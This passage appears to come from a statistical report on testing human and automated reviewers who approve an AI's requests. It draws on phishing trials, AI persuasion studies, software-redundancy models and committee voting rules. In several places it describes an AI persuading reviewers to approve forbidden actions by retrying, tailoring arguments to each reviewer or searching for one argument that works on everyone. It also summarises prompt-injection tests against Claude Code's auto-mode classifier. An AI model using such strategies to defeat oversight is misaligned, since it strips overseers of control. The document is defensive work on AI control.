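We can estimate how much of this reflects differences between people by calculating what would have happened without them. The centre sent 147,901 emails, about 7.5 per employee, and 12.7% led to a click. If every employee had clicked on each email with probability 12.7%, about 64% would have clicked at least once. The real figure is 56% because the clicks were concentrated on fewer people. A beta-binomial model with the same average reproduces this figure when r is about 0.07.

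| Employees who clicked | Observed | Expected if all were alike | Expected if r = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once | 56% | 64% | 56% |
| At least twice | 25.9% | 25% | 25% |
| At least three times | 9.8% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| At least four times | 3.5% | 0.9% | 3.1% |

The value 0.07 comes from the first row alone, so the close agreement in the other three rows is some evidence that the model is suitable. The number of people who clicked at least four times was nearly four times what we would expect if everyone were equally likely to click. But r is small enough that a good record gives little assurance. Ho and colleagues report that hundreds of employees avoided the first seven lures and clicked on the eighth. Under the fitted model, an employee who has avoided seven lures still has an 8.3% chance of clicking on the next average lure, compared with 12.7% for an employee we know nothing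 about.

The fit is rough. It treats all lures as equally strong, which slightly understates how much people differ, so the true r for this pool is probably somewhat higher. But differences in email habits may have inflated the estimate. The researchers excluded staff who never logged in during the study, but people who rarely read email would still have looked very hard to fool.

There are also good reasons not to assume that r is 0.07 for reviewers. A click is quick and often thoughtless, while approving a request is a decision that is part of a reviewer's job. Ho and colleagues note that results might differ if failure meant entering a password on the fake page. The lures were templates from a commercial library, were the same for thousands of people, and could not answer questions. An AI that adapts its argument to the listener might find a weakness in almost everybody, which would make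 reviewers more alike, or it might persuade a few reviewers every time and the rest never. The data also come from a single organisation.

### Estimating each reviewer's own rate

Suppose that one of the six reviewers had failed two of five trials and the others none. *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2018) describes three strategies for analyzing experiments that test the same people repeatedly. One, complete pooling, adds up everyone's results and gives all six reviewers the same failure rate, 2/30 or 6.7%, which ignores the only evidence we have that one reviewer is weaker. Another, no pooling, estimates each reviewer's rate separately. It gives 40% for the reviewer who failed and 0% for the other five, although five trials each are too few to show that those five never fail.

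Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each reviewer's own result towards the group's average. In the beta-binomial model, a reviewer with k failures in m trials has an estimated failure rate of

(a + k) / (a + b + m)

*Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics* (2018) applies this formula to crime rates in towns, where a single crime in a tiny town produces an alarming rate. The group's results act like a + b extra trials for each reviewer, where a + b equals 1/r − 1. That is about 13 trials if r is 0.07 but only 4 if r is 0.2. As *Rgbp* (2016) explains, the estimate relies more on the group's results than on the reviewer's own when a + b is larger than the number of trials the reviewer had, which here is five.

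| Method | Reviewer with two failures | Each of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 40% | 0% |
| Partial pooling, r = 0.5 | 34% | 1.1% |
| Partial pooling, r = 0.2 | 25% | 3.0% |
| Partial pooling, r = 0.07 | 16% | 4.8% |
| Complete pooling | 6.7% | 6.7% |

These figures take the group's average to be exactly 6.7%, although that is itself a shaky estimate from two failures.

Partial pooling fits the existing results less closely, but *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) points out that it generally predicts new results more reliably. This is because extreme records are partly luck, which does not carry over to new trials. Even the hospital employee who failed every phishing test would get an estimated failure rate of about 46%, assuming eight emails and an r of 0.07. The calculation supports Dameff and Mirian's advice that companies stop punishing employees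 for failing phishing tests, since one or two failures usually reflect the lure and chance more than the person.

The method is less suitable for deciding who may approve the most dangerous requests. If the reviewer who failed twice does approve 40% of forbidden requests, partial pooling makes that person look safer than they are.

### Why six reviewers cannot supply r

Both the bound for a larger pool and the estimates for individual reviewers depend on r, but a test on six people gives almost no information about r. If there are no failures, any value of r is compatible with the results. With an average failure rate of 5%, for example, the probability of thirty refusals is 21% if all reviewers are alike and 74% if each of them always or never fails. A test with no failures therefore cannot rule out large differences between reviewers, and if anything such a result is more likely when the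 differences are large.

A few failures are only weak evidence of whether reviewers differ. When two of the thirty trials end in wrongful approvals, the same reviewer makes both 14% of the time if the reviewers are all alike, and 47% of the time if r is 0.2 and the average failure rate is 6.7%. Two failures by one reviewer would therefore favour the view that reviewers differ by a factor of only about three.

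Official statisticians face a similar problem in health surveys. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out when the US agency may publish a percentage. If nobody in the sample has the condition, the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size is undefined. The standards then use the plain sample size and have an official review the result before publication. For the six-reviewer test, that size is thirty, which gives 9.5% again. The standards also require a review if an estimate has fewer than eight degrees of freedom. In a simple design like this one, the degrees of freedom are the number of people minus one, so the six-reviewer test has five.

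Anglin's simulations give some idea of how well the effective number works when failures do occur. She simulated 2,000 people for whom a classifier was right 90% of the time on average, with an r of about 0.1, and repeatedly sampled 5 to 50 of them. With twenty people and about thirty texts each, one type of 95% interval based on the effective number contained the true rate in 93.0% of samples. A further correction for the small number of people raised this to 94.7%. With six people, the correction would reduce an effective number of 16.7 to 9.7, because so few people provide little information about how people vary. Most companies would also hope for reviewers with an average error rate much lower than the 10% in these simulations. For rates closer to zero, *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* recommends other methods but adds that nobody had evaluated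 the versions in its software on clustered data.

The company therefore has to take a value of r from a larger study or show how the bound changes over a range of values. The phishing trial suggests 0.07, but it measured something somewhat different, so a careful report would also give results for 0.2 and 0.5. Calculated with the effective number, the upper bound on the larger pool's failure rate is 12% for r = 0.07, 16.5% for 0.2 and 26% for 0.5. A reader who rejects all three values can use the bound of 39% instead.

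Testing the same six people more often is a poor substitute for testing more people. The effective number of trials cannot exceed 6/r, however large m becomes. That limit is 86 if r is 0.07, 30 if it is 0.2 and 12 if it is 0.5. With an r of 0.2, a thousand trials on each of the six reviewers would estimate the larger pool's average no more precisely than one trial on each of thirty reviewers.

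## Differences between attacks, and between the test and the real threat

The company would still learn little from testing thirty reviewers once each if all thirty heard the same argument. The test would sample only one attack, and if that attack failed, the upper bound would be 95%, as it was after the open-source maintainer's single refusal.

Psychologists have long known about this problem. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticised experiments that tested many people on a short list of words and then drew conclusions about the whole language. A different list might have given a different result, and testing more people on the same words could not reveal that. In *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny made the same criticism of experiments that use a few photographs or short stories. They recommended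 analysing the materials as a sample, as researchers already do with participants.

### Reviewers and attacks in one formula

A design in which every reviewer faces every attack is called crossed. If J reviewers each face the same K attacks, the variance of the estimated failure rate is approximately

reviewer variance / J + attack variance / K + residual variance / (J × K)

The reviewer variance measures how much failure rates differ between reviewers, and the attack variance measures how much success rates differ between attacks. The residual variance covers everything else, including luck and any weakness a particular reviewer has for a particular argument.

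We can put numbers into the formula from the hospital phishing trial, where the best lure was seventeen times as effective as the worst. With an average click rate of 12.7%, the total variance of a single outcome is 0.127 × 0.873, or 0.111. The intraclass correlation of 0.07 assigns 0.0078 of that to differences between people. The ten lures' click rates have a variance of 0.0099, so differences between lures mattered slightly more. The remaining 0.0932 is residual. For six reviewers and five attacks, the formula gives

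0.0078/6 + 0.0099/5 + 0.0932/30 = 0.0064

The standard error is the square root of this, or 8.0 percentage points. Thirty independent trials would give 6.1.

| Design | Trials | Standard error | Share of the variance due to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 reviewers, 1 attack | 30 | 11.5 points | 75% |
| 6 reviewers, 5 attacks | 30 | 8.0 points | 31% |
| 600 reviewers, 5 attacks | 3,000 | 4.5 points | 98% |

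The third design has a hundred times as many trials as the second, but its standard error is still more than half the second's, because adding reviewers does not reduce the error that comes from differences between attacks.

After a test with no failures, the company can't estimate any of these variances, but it can still calculate a bound that holds whatever they are. It can pick out five of the thirty trials: the first reviewer with the first attack, the second reviewer with the second attack, and so on up to the fifth. No reviewer or attack appears twice in these five trials, so they are independent if the company drew both reviewers and attacks at random. The chance that all thirty trials end in refusal can't be higher than the chance that these five do, which is (1 − p)^5. Setting that to 0.05 gives an upper bound of 45% on p. The earlier figure of 39%, from six independent reviewers,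 applies if the company only wants to know about the five attacks it tested, or if it used a new attack in every trial.

Attacks are harder to sample at random than people, because there is no complete list of persuasive arguments as there is of a company's staff. A test team could have an AI write several hundred attacks and pick five at random. The bound would then cover attacks that this AI writes when given the same instructions. If a security specialist chooses the five attacks instead, the bound depends on the specialist's judgement that other attacks would do no better.

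### 720 attempts from 72 scenarios

The same difficulty arises when the reviewer is a machine. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks the assistant's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, on the versions available on 17 July 2026. The firm wrote 72 scenarios in which material the assistant reads contains hidden instructions, for instance to send private data to a stranger, and ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models.

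If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the firm would effectively have made only 72 attempts, and the bound would be 4.1%. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the effective number of attempts is 131 and the bound is 2.3%. Even the 4.1% bound holds only if the 72 scenarios are a fair sample of the attacks a real opponent would use.

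Runs of the same scenario do not always end the same way. OpenAI's Codex, a competing product, failed in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) with its own automatic reviewer. If all ten runs of each scenario had ended alike, the number of failures would be a multiple of ten. The 42 failures could come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42, and the margin of error depends heavily on how many scenarios were involved.

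The clean record is also weak evidence about the classifier. With auto mode switched off and no additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts. The models ignored nearly every hidden instruction on their own, so the classifier had almost nothing to block. Trajectory Labs also developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks developed against the newer models might have worked better.

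In a second test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, looked for the classifier's weak points by inserting harmful behaviour into records of real programming sessions. The classifier at first missed 12% of these attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, which is fair, since the attacks were designed to get through. By the same reasoning, zero successes in 720 attempts doesn't establish the failure rate against a determined opponent.

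### The average attack and the best one

A failure rate averaged over attacks describes an opponent who picks an attack at random. A real opponent would use its best one. In the phishing trial, switching from a random lure to the best lure would have raised the click rate from about 13% to 31%.

If the company cares only about its own six reviewers and the five attacks it tried, thirty refusals put the average failure rate below 9.5%. But only six reviewers faced each attack, so the strongest of the five could still succeed 39% of the time.

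Attacks outside the test are a bigger worry. If one argument in a hundred persuades everybody and the others persuade nobody, the average failure rate is 1%, and a test with five randomly chosen arguments misses the persuasive kind 95% of the time. An AI that can try out a hundred arguments beforehand would have a 63% chance of finding one that works on every reviewer in the company, and with three hundred arguments the chance would be 95%.

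This requires finding out which argument is best. The AI could learn from earlier refusals or practise on other people. It could also practise on simulated reviewers, although these may be a poor guide. The model that Akbulut and colleagues tested produced manipulative cues more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

Retrying is the other advantage that an average leaves out. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

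1 − (1 − p)^k

At a failure rate of 3%, this gives 26% for ten attempts and 60% for thirty. The formula is exact only if every attempt has the same chance of success and a refusal does not change the chance for the next attempt. Both conditions hold if the AI brings a new, randomly chosen argument to a new, randomly chosen reviewer each time. They fail in several common situations:

- The AI keeps returning to one reviewer. If 10% of reviewers approve everything and the rest approve nothing, ten attempts on a randomly chosen reviewer succeed 10% of the time. The formula gives 65%.
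- The AI learns from each refusal, or the reviewer gets tired of refusing. Later attempts are then more likely to succeed than the first, and the formula gives too low a figure.
- The reviewer reports the first attempt and the company shuts the AI down. Then k is 1, whatever the AI had planned.

Claude Code has a partial limit of this kind. It goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session. If we take Apollo's 7% as the chance that an attack gets past the classifier, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 20% of the time, and at least one of twenty would succeed 77% of the time. An AI that repeated the same command would probably do worse, because a classifier that has blocked a command once is likely to block it again. A reviewer's failure rate is therefore hard to use unless the company also knows how many attempts its system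 allows.

### Learning from experiments on other people

A company can run so few trials of its own that evidence from large persuasion experiments would help. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI and skilled human persuaders so far. In its four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. The first three experiments were about ten British policy proposals. Participants rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

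| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered within a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the shift in opinion, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A test should therefore let the AI write as much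 and as fast as it could on the real system, with the same cap on request length if there is one.

Their analysis treats both the persuaders and the people they talked to as samples, but not the ten proposals, so its margins of error apply only to those ten. Clark objected to this practice, although it probably does little harm here. The AI beat the human persuaders on every proposal, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. If the ten were a random sample of proposals, we could say with 95% confidence that the AI would win on at least 74% of similar ones. They were not a random sample, because the debaters had voted for the proposals they expected to argue best, but this should have helped the humans.

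Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. The odds of a reversal were about two to three times as high with the AI. A reversal is closer to a wrongful approval than an average shift in opinion is. A company might save effort by having colleagues play the attacker in its test. If the same odds ratios applied to its reviewers, an upper bound of 9.5% on their failure rate against colleagues would correspond to roughly 16% to 23% against an AI.

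In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. This shows that the AI's lead extends beyond rating-scale answers to donating money, though £1 is a small amount to risk.

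Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would not help if a reviewer had already approved copying a database. Requiring reviewers to wait a day before approving might help, but a follow-up after several months can't show how much persuasion wears off in a day.

Transferring such results to reviewers is risky. Akbulut and colleagues found differences between fields and countries, and also found that the choice of measure could reverse a comparison. In the health and public policy experiments, Indian participants were more willing than the others to act or spend money, but fewer of them became more convinced of the view they already held. Measuring only belief would have made them seem harder to influence.

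Their results also suggest that it is difficult to judge an attack's strength by reading it. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while disparaging other groups or casting doubt on the participant's surroundings was associated with more change in belief. These are correlations, and the team did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may, for instance, have turned to guilt when it was already failing to persuade the participant. But a test team that chose its strongest attacks by counting manipulative phrases could easily choose the wrong ones, so it would have to try them on people first.

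### The dispute over persuasion outside the laboratory

Several writers doubt that experiments of this kind are a good guide to persuasion in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Researchers pay participants to sit down with a chatbot, whereas a political campaign has to reach people who are busy with other things. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for this by considering both whether voters receive a message and whether they then accept it. According to Simon, they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an AI and $100 with traditional methods. The saving is real, but much less dramatic than the laboratory results.

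Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that if these models were as powerful as the experiments suggest, we should see the effects, because every campaign and intelligence agency can now use them. He says there is no evidence of any effects, and his explanation is that AIs "can't make you listen". Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion more hesitantly, adding that we understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or computer security. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also leaves the question open, because the most effective persuasion in its research took place in long conversations full of information, and it is unclear how many people would choose to have them.

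The point about attention is convincing for elections. The absence of known cases is weaker evidence. We don't know how many attempts there have been, so we can't calculate an upper bound on the success rate, and outsiders may not notice a successful campaign of persuasion. Tadepalli's flat "no" therefore seems too strong, and Linch's "probably not" is easier to defend.

The argument about attention is little reassurance for reviewers, because their job is to read what the AI sends them. The AI has their attention from the start and may have it every day. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how a capable AI could also influence a person's close colleagues and much of the information that person sees. This is speculation about future systems, but it matters for test design. A reviewer who phones a colleague during a trial gets independent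 advice, but in real work the AI might have spoken to that colleague first.

Other features of the job should make reviewers harder to persuade than the people in these experiments. Reviewers have written rules, can inspect the logs and can refuse without giving a reason, whereas participants break no rule by changing their minds about a policy and usually can't look anything up during the conversation. A shift of 14 points on a rating scale also can't be converted into a failure rate, because it might win over an undecided reviewer but make no difference to one who was certain.

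Large experiments can show that strong attackers exist, and that weak results with human attackers or short messages may be misleading. But they can't measure the reviewers' failure rate, because nobody knows how much protection the rules and the opportunity to check provide. Measuring the failure rate requires trials in the reviewers' own working conditions.

### When the model changes

A result from such trials applies only to the model that carried out the attacks. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. If a company tests its reviewers against one model and then deploys another, the upper bound it calculated for the reviewers' failure rate does not apply to the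 new model.

This can happen even if the model keeps the same name. The UK AI Security Institute expects persuasive ability to grow more through post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, than through larger models. A developer can change a model's post-training in a routine update. Replaying the old attacks after an update would not show how often reviewers fail against the updated model, because those attacks use the old model's arguments.

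Automated reviewers change as well. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of its automatic reviewer shortly before the comparison appeared, and that this could change the results. Human reviewers change more slowly, but they leave, gain experience and hear about earlier tests.

The old trials are still informative, since a new model may well resemble the previous one. A Bayesian analysis can include them but give them less weight. Suppose the company starts from the uniform prior, has thirty clean trials with the old model and adds ten clean trials with the new one. If it counts the old trials in full, there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 7%. If it ignores them, that limit rises to 24%, and if it counts each old trial as a third of a new one, the limit is 13%. To choose the weight, the company needs some idea of how much successive models differ in their power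 to persuade reviewers. It can only learn that by repeating its test each time the model changes and keeping the results.

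## Committees whose members fail together

A company that doesn't trust a single reviewer can require two to approve each request. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 5% of forbidden requests. If their errors are independent, both will approve 0.25% of forbidden requests, or one in 400. Requiring a third reviewer with the same error rate would, under the same assumption, lower this to one in 8,000.

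A committee is a group of reviewers who decide on the same request. Its joint failure rate is the probability that enough members wrongly approve a request for it to pass. If two reviewers must both approve and each fails 5% of the time, their joint failure rate could be anywhere from 0%, if they never fail on the same request, to 5%, if they always do. Multiplying the two rates, which gives 0.25%, is correct only if their failures are independent.

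Two people judging the same request are unlikely to fail independently. Both hear the same argument, and an argument that has convinced one person is probably more persuasive than average. Both may also rely on the same facts. If the AI has summarised the logs and left something out, two careful people can reach the same wrong conclusion. The second reviewer may also see the first one's approval and check less thoroughly.

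The two approvers may also discuss the request. If both must approve, one refusal already stops it, so discussion helps only when they notice a problem together that neither would have noticed alone. It does harm whenever one of them talks the other out of refusing.

### When some attacks are stronger than others

Suppose two reviewers never communicate, and the only thing they share is the attack. Let q be the share of reviewers in the pool whom a particular attack would persuade. Two reviewers picked at random will both approve that attack with probability q × q. Over many attacks, the joint failure rate is therefore the average of q², written E[q²]. Multiplying the two failure rates gives (E[q])², the square of the average. The gap between these is the variance of q:

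E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q)

Multiplying two reviewers' failure rates underestimates how often both fail, unless every attack is equally strong, because it leaves out the variance in attack strength. If half of all attacks persuade nobody and the other half persuade 10% of reviewers, each reviewer fails 5% of the time. Both fail half of 10% × 10% of the time, or 0.5%, which is twice the 0.25% that multiplying gives. If one attack in twenty persuades everybody and the rest persuade nobody, each reviewer still fails 5% of the time, but both fail on the same attacks, so requiring a second approval doesn't reduce the failure rate.

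Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived this result for computer programs. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write several versions and combining their outputs by vote. Eckhardt and Lee showed that even versions written by teams with no contact fail together more often than they would by chance, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. In our case, the reviewers correspond to the programs and the attacks to the inputs.

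The hospital phishing trial provides real values of q, since thousands of employees received each of its ten lures. If we treat a click as a wrongful approval and give the ten lures equal weight, the average is 12.6% and the variance is 0.0089. (The 0.0099 used earlier was an estimate for all lures of this type, whereas 0.0089 describes only these ten.)

| Approvals needed | If failures were independent | Ten lures, equally often | Best lure every time |
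|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 12.6% | 12.6% | 30.8% |
| Two out of two | 1.6% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| Three out of three | 0.20% | 0.61% | 2.9% |

After one person has clicked, a second clicks on the same lure 20% of the time instead of 12.6%, because the first click is evidence that the lure is persuasive. After two clicks, a third person clicks 24% of the time. All three people therefore click three times as often as they would if their clicks were independent.

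The last column describes an attacker who knows which lure works best and uses only that one. Failure rates then don't vary between lures, so multiplying them is correct again, but the rate to multiply is 30.8%. With two signatures required, the best lure succeeds 9.5% of the time, not far below the rate for an average lure with one signature.

These ratios may understate how often reviewers fail together when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which programs handle 99% of inputs perfectly and most failures come from two rare, difficult inputs. A single program fails 0.58% of the time and a pair fails together 0.37% of the time, but if failures were independent, the pair would fail together only 0.003% of the time. Similarly, if reviewers are almost perfect against ordinary attacks and fail mainly against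 a few brilliant ones, a second reviewer would help much less than the low failure rate suggests.

### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of one program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests and was then run on a million randomly generated cases.

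Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, including two cases where eight versions failed. About half of the faults involved two or more versions. For instance, four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers.

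Separate training did not prevent shared faults, which turned up in versions from both universities. Experience did not prevent them either, since the student who had worked most on systems of this kind wrote a program that shared several faults with others. A company therefore can't assume that its second reviewer will fail independently of the first just because that person comes from another department or is very senior.

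The extra versions still helped. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three of these programs, deciding by majority, failed on average about a tenth as often as single programs. But the groups varied widely, and some were less reliable than some single programs. The average over many possible committees is therefore a poor guide to how reliable any one company's committee is.

The students made the same mistakes by accident, but an AI trying to get approval would benefit from finding arguments that work on every reviewer. Its reviewers might therefore fail together more often than the students' programs did.

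### Reviewers with different weaknesses

The variance formula assumes that both reviewers come from the same pool, so an attack that is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. They considered programs written by different methods, each with its own difficult inputs. If an attack persuades reviewers of type A with probability q_A and reviewers of type B with probability q_B, the joint failure rate of a mixed pair is

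E[q_A] × E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B)

The covariance is positive if the same attacks tend to work on both types. It is negative if the attacks that work on one type tend to fail on the other, and the pair then does better than independent reviewers would.

Suppose half of the attacks use technical arguments and half use commercial ones. An engineer falls for 1% of the technical attacks and 9% of the commercial ones, while an accountant has the opposite weakness. Each fails on 5% of attacks overall, so multiplying their failure rates would give a joint failure rate of 0.25% for any pair. But two engineers fail together on 0.41% of attacks, and an engineer and an accountant on 0.09%.

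Negative covariance may be hard to find in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two experiments and found it positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. Even without negative covariance, a mixed pair should fail together less often than two reviewers of the same type, as long as the two types differ at all and are equally reliable on average.

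If reviewers differ in reliability, the choice is harder, because a second reviewer who is very different from the first but much less reliable can be a worse partner than a second engineer. The best pair can also contain neither of the two best individuals.

Every program received the same input, but an AI may be able to write to each reviewer separately. It could then send the commercial argument to the engineer and the technical one to the accountant. Each would fail 9% of the time, and both would fail on 0.81% of attacks, nine times the original figure. The benefit of different weaknesses therefore depends on both reviewers seeing the same text.

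### When the second reviewer knows what the first decided

The analysis so far assumes that the reviewers have no contact. Nuclear safety analysts have long needed figures for people who influence each other, and for one person's successive mistakes. The standard source is Guttmann and Swain's 1983 *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, whose method is called THERP. It has five levels of dependence, each with a formula that gives the second task's failure rate after the first has failed, based on k, the second task's failure rate on its own. The figures below apply the formulas to two reviewers who each fail 5% of the time.

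| Level of dependence | Formula | Second reviewer's failure rate after the first has failed | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 5% | 0.25% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 9.75% | 0.49% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 18.6% | 0.93% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 52.5% | 2.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% |

We can read the formulas as describing a second reviewer who sometimes copies the first and otherwise decides alone. At low dependence the second reviewer copies one time in twenty, at moderate dependence one time in seven, and at high dependence half the time.

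Analysts choose the level of dependence largely by judgement, considering factors such as how close the two tasks are in time and space and how closely they are related. Their choice can change the joint failure rate by a factor of up to twenty. The percentages behind the levels are also a matter of judgement. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them once there were data. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

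For comparison, the phishing lures produce a dependence of 8%, which is between low and moderate. This comes purely from differences between the lures, among people who mostly didn't know what their colleagues had done with the same email. Deference to colleagues would increase the dependence further.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the percentages from student operators running a simulated nuclear plant. If the first task failed in w trials and both tasks failed in m of those, the estimated dependence is

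(m − wk) / (w × (1 − k))

Their estimates for eight pairs of tasks range from 20% to 100%. But each pair had only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. For one pair, the second task failed in one of the four trials where the first failed, which is compatible with any conditional rate from about 1% to 75%.

They also set k to 0.1%, a standard value from another method, because the failure rates observed in the experiment might already include the effects of dependence. The students failed far more often than that. In one pair of tasks, they failed the second about a third of the time, and using that rate for k would lower the estimated dependence from 53% to about 30%. The experiment also measured successive mistakes by the same person, so even a precise estimate would not tell us how strongly one reviewer influences another. The experiment mainly shows how to do the calculation and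 how many joint failures are needed for it.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has documented a newer method that doesn't use fixed levels. The analyst asks how the first failure changes the situation for the next person, then recalculates that person's failure rate accordingly. For a second reviewer, the new situation might include a colleague's signature on the request and a closer deadline. This is more sensible than choosing between "low" and "moderate", but someone still has to supply the numbers for the calculation.

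### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dangerous drug before a patient receives it. *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024), the consultancy Human Reliability's review of research on checking, distinguishes two ways of doing this. In an independent check, each person verifies the information separately. In a primed check, the first person shares information with the second, perhaps by reading out the dose they calculated. The second person may then look for confirmation, and finds fewer errors as a result.

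Independent checks are hard to sustain even where the rules require them. In focus groups, intensive care nurses described obstacles that included a ward layout that made it difficult to find a colleague, competing priorities, and complacency about a routine task. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019), a newsletter on medical errors, warns of second checkers who simply sign, and cites patients who received the wrong blood after two people had supposedly verified it. Patient Safety Solutions also describes a records system that locked the nurse's computer until a second nurse had signed. Finding a second nurse took between 2 and 32 minutes, averaging 7.5, and a nurse called away from other patients to sign has a strong incentive to hurry.

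These accounts describe how checking goes wrong but don't give a failure rate that we could borrow. Also, a wrong dose doesn't come with an argument for approving it. The accounts do suggest that companies could take an easy precaution by hiding the first reviewer's decision and comments until the second has decided. This removes deference to the first reviewer, but both reviewers would still be reading the same argument.

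### Voting rules

Requiring everyone to agree also blocks more legitimate requests. If each reviewer independently refuses 5% of legitimate requests, two reviewers block 9.75% of them and three block 14.3%. A company may therefore prefer a majority vote.

The classic argument for majorities is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than a single voter and becomes almost infallible as the group grows. Krishna Ladha's *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992) showed that majorities can still beat individuals when votes are correlated, provided the average correlation is low enough.

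The phishing lures fit this. If three people vote and two approvals are enough, the failure rate is the average of 3q² − 2q³.

| Rule for three people | If failures were independent | Ten lures, equally often | Best lure every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.20% | 0.61% | 2.9% |
| Two approvals are enough | 4.4% | 6.3% | 22.6% |
| One approval is enough | 33.3% | 31.1% | 66.9% |

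A majority of three fails half as often as a single person, a much smaller improvement than unanimity gives. The last row describes a company where the AI may ask three people in turn and needs only one yes. This is far worse than having a single reviewer, and it can easily happen by accident if nobody tells the next person about a refusal.

Majority voting works poorly against attacks that persuade most reviewers. Suppose that one attack in ten persuades 60% of reviewers and the others persuade nobody. A single reviewer fails 6% of the time, a majority of three 6.5% and a majority of five 6.8%. As the committee grows, its failure rate approaches 10%, because a large committee almost always votes the way most reviewers would, and the strong attack persuades most of them. Eckhardt and Lee describe the same effect in programs, and a case in which seven versions are better than fewer or more.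 Under a unanimity rule, three reviewers would fail together on 2.2% of all attacks, and adding more reviewers would keep reducing the rate.

Mixing different types of reviewer also helps less reliably under majority rule. When a committee fails only if every member is wrong, and the types are equally good, the best policy is to divide the seats as evenly as possible among them. Littlewood and Miller found no such simple rule for two votes out of three, and one can construct cases where a mixed trio does worse than three reviewers of the same type.

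### What trials can show about a committee

The obvious test, staging attacks on whole committees and counting the joint failures, will usually find none. If the true joint failure rate is 0.25%, a hundred committee trials have a 78% chance of showing no joint failure, which would put the upper bound on the rate at 3.0%. Lowering that bound to 0.25% would take 1,197 trials without a joint failure, each using two reviewers' time.

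The company can use its tests of individual reviewers to limit its estimate of how often a two-person committee fails. If both members must approve, the committee fails only when both of them fail, so its failure rate is never higher than that of the better member. Without knowing how dependent the members' failures are, the company can't assume the committee does any better than that. In the six-reviewer example, the upper bound on the failure rate against attacks of the kind tested is 9.5% for a pair drawn at random from the six, the same as for a single reviewer. For two particular people, the bound is 45%, because each faced only five attacks.

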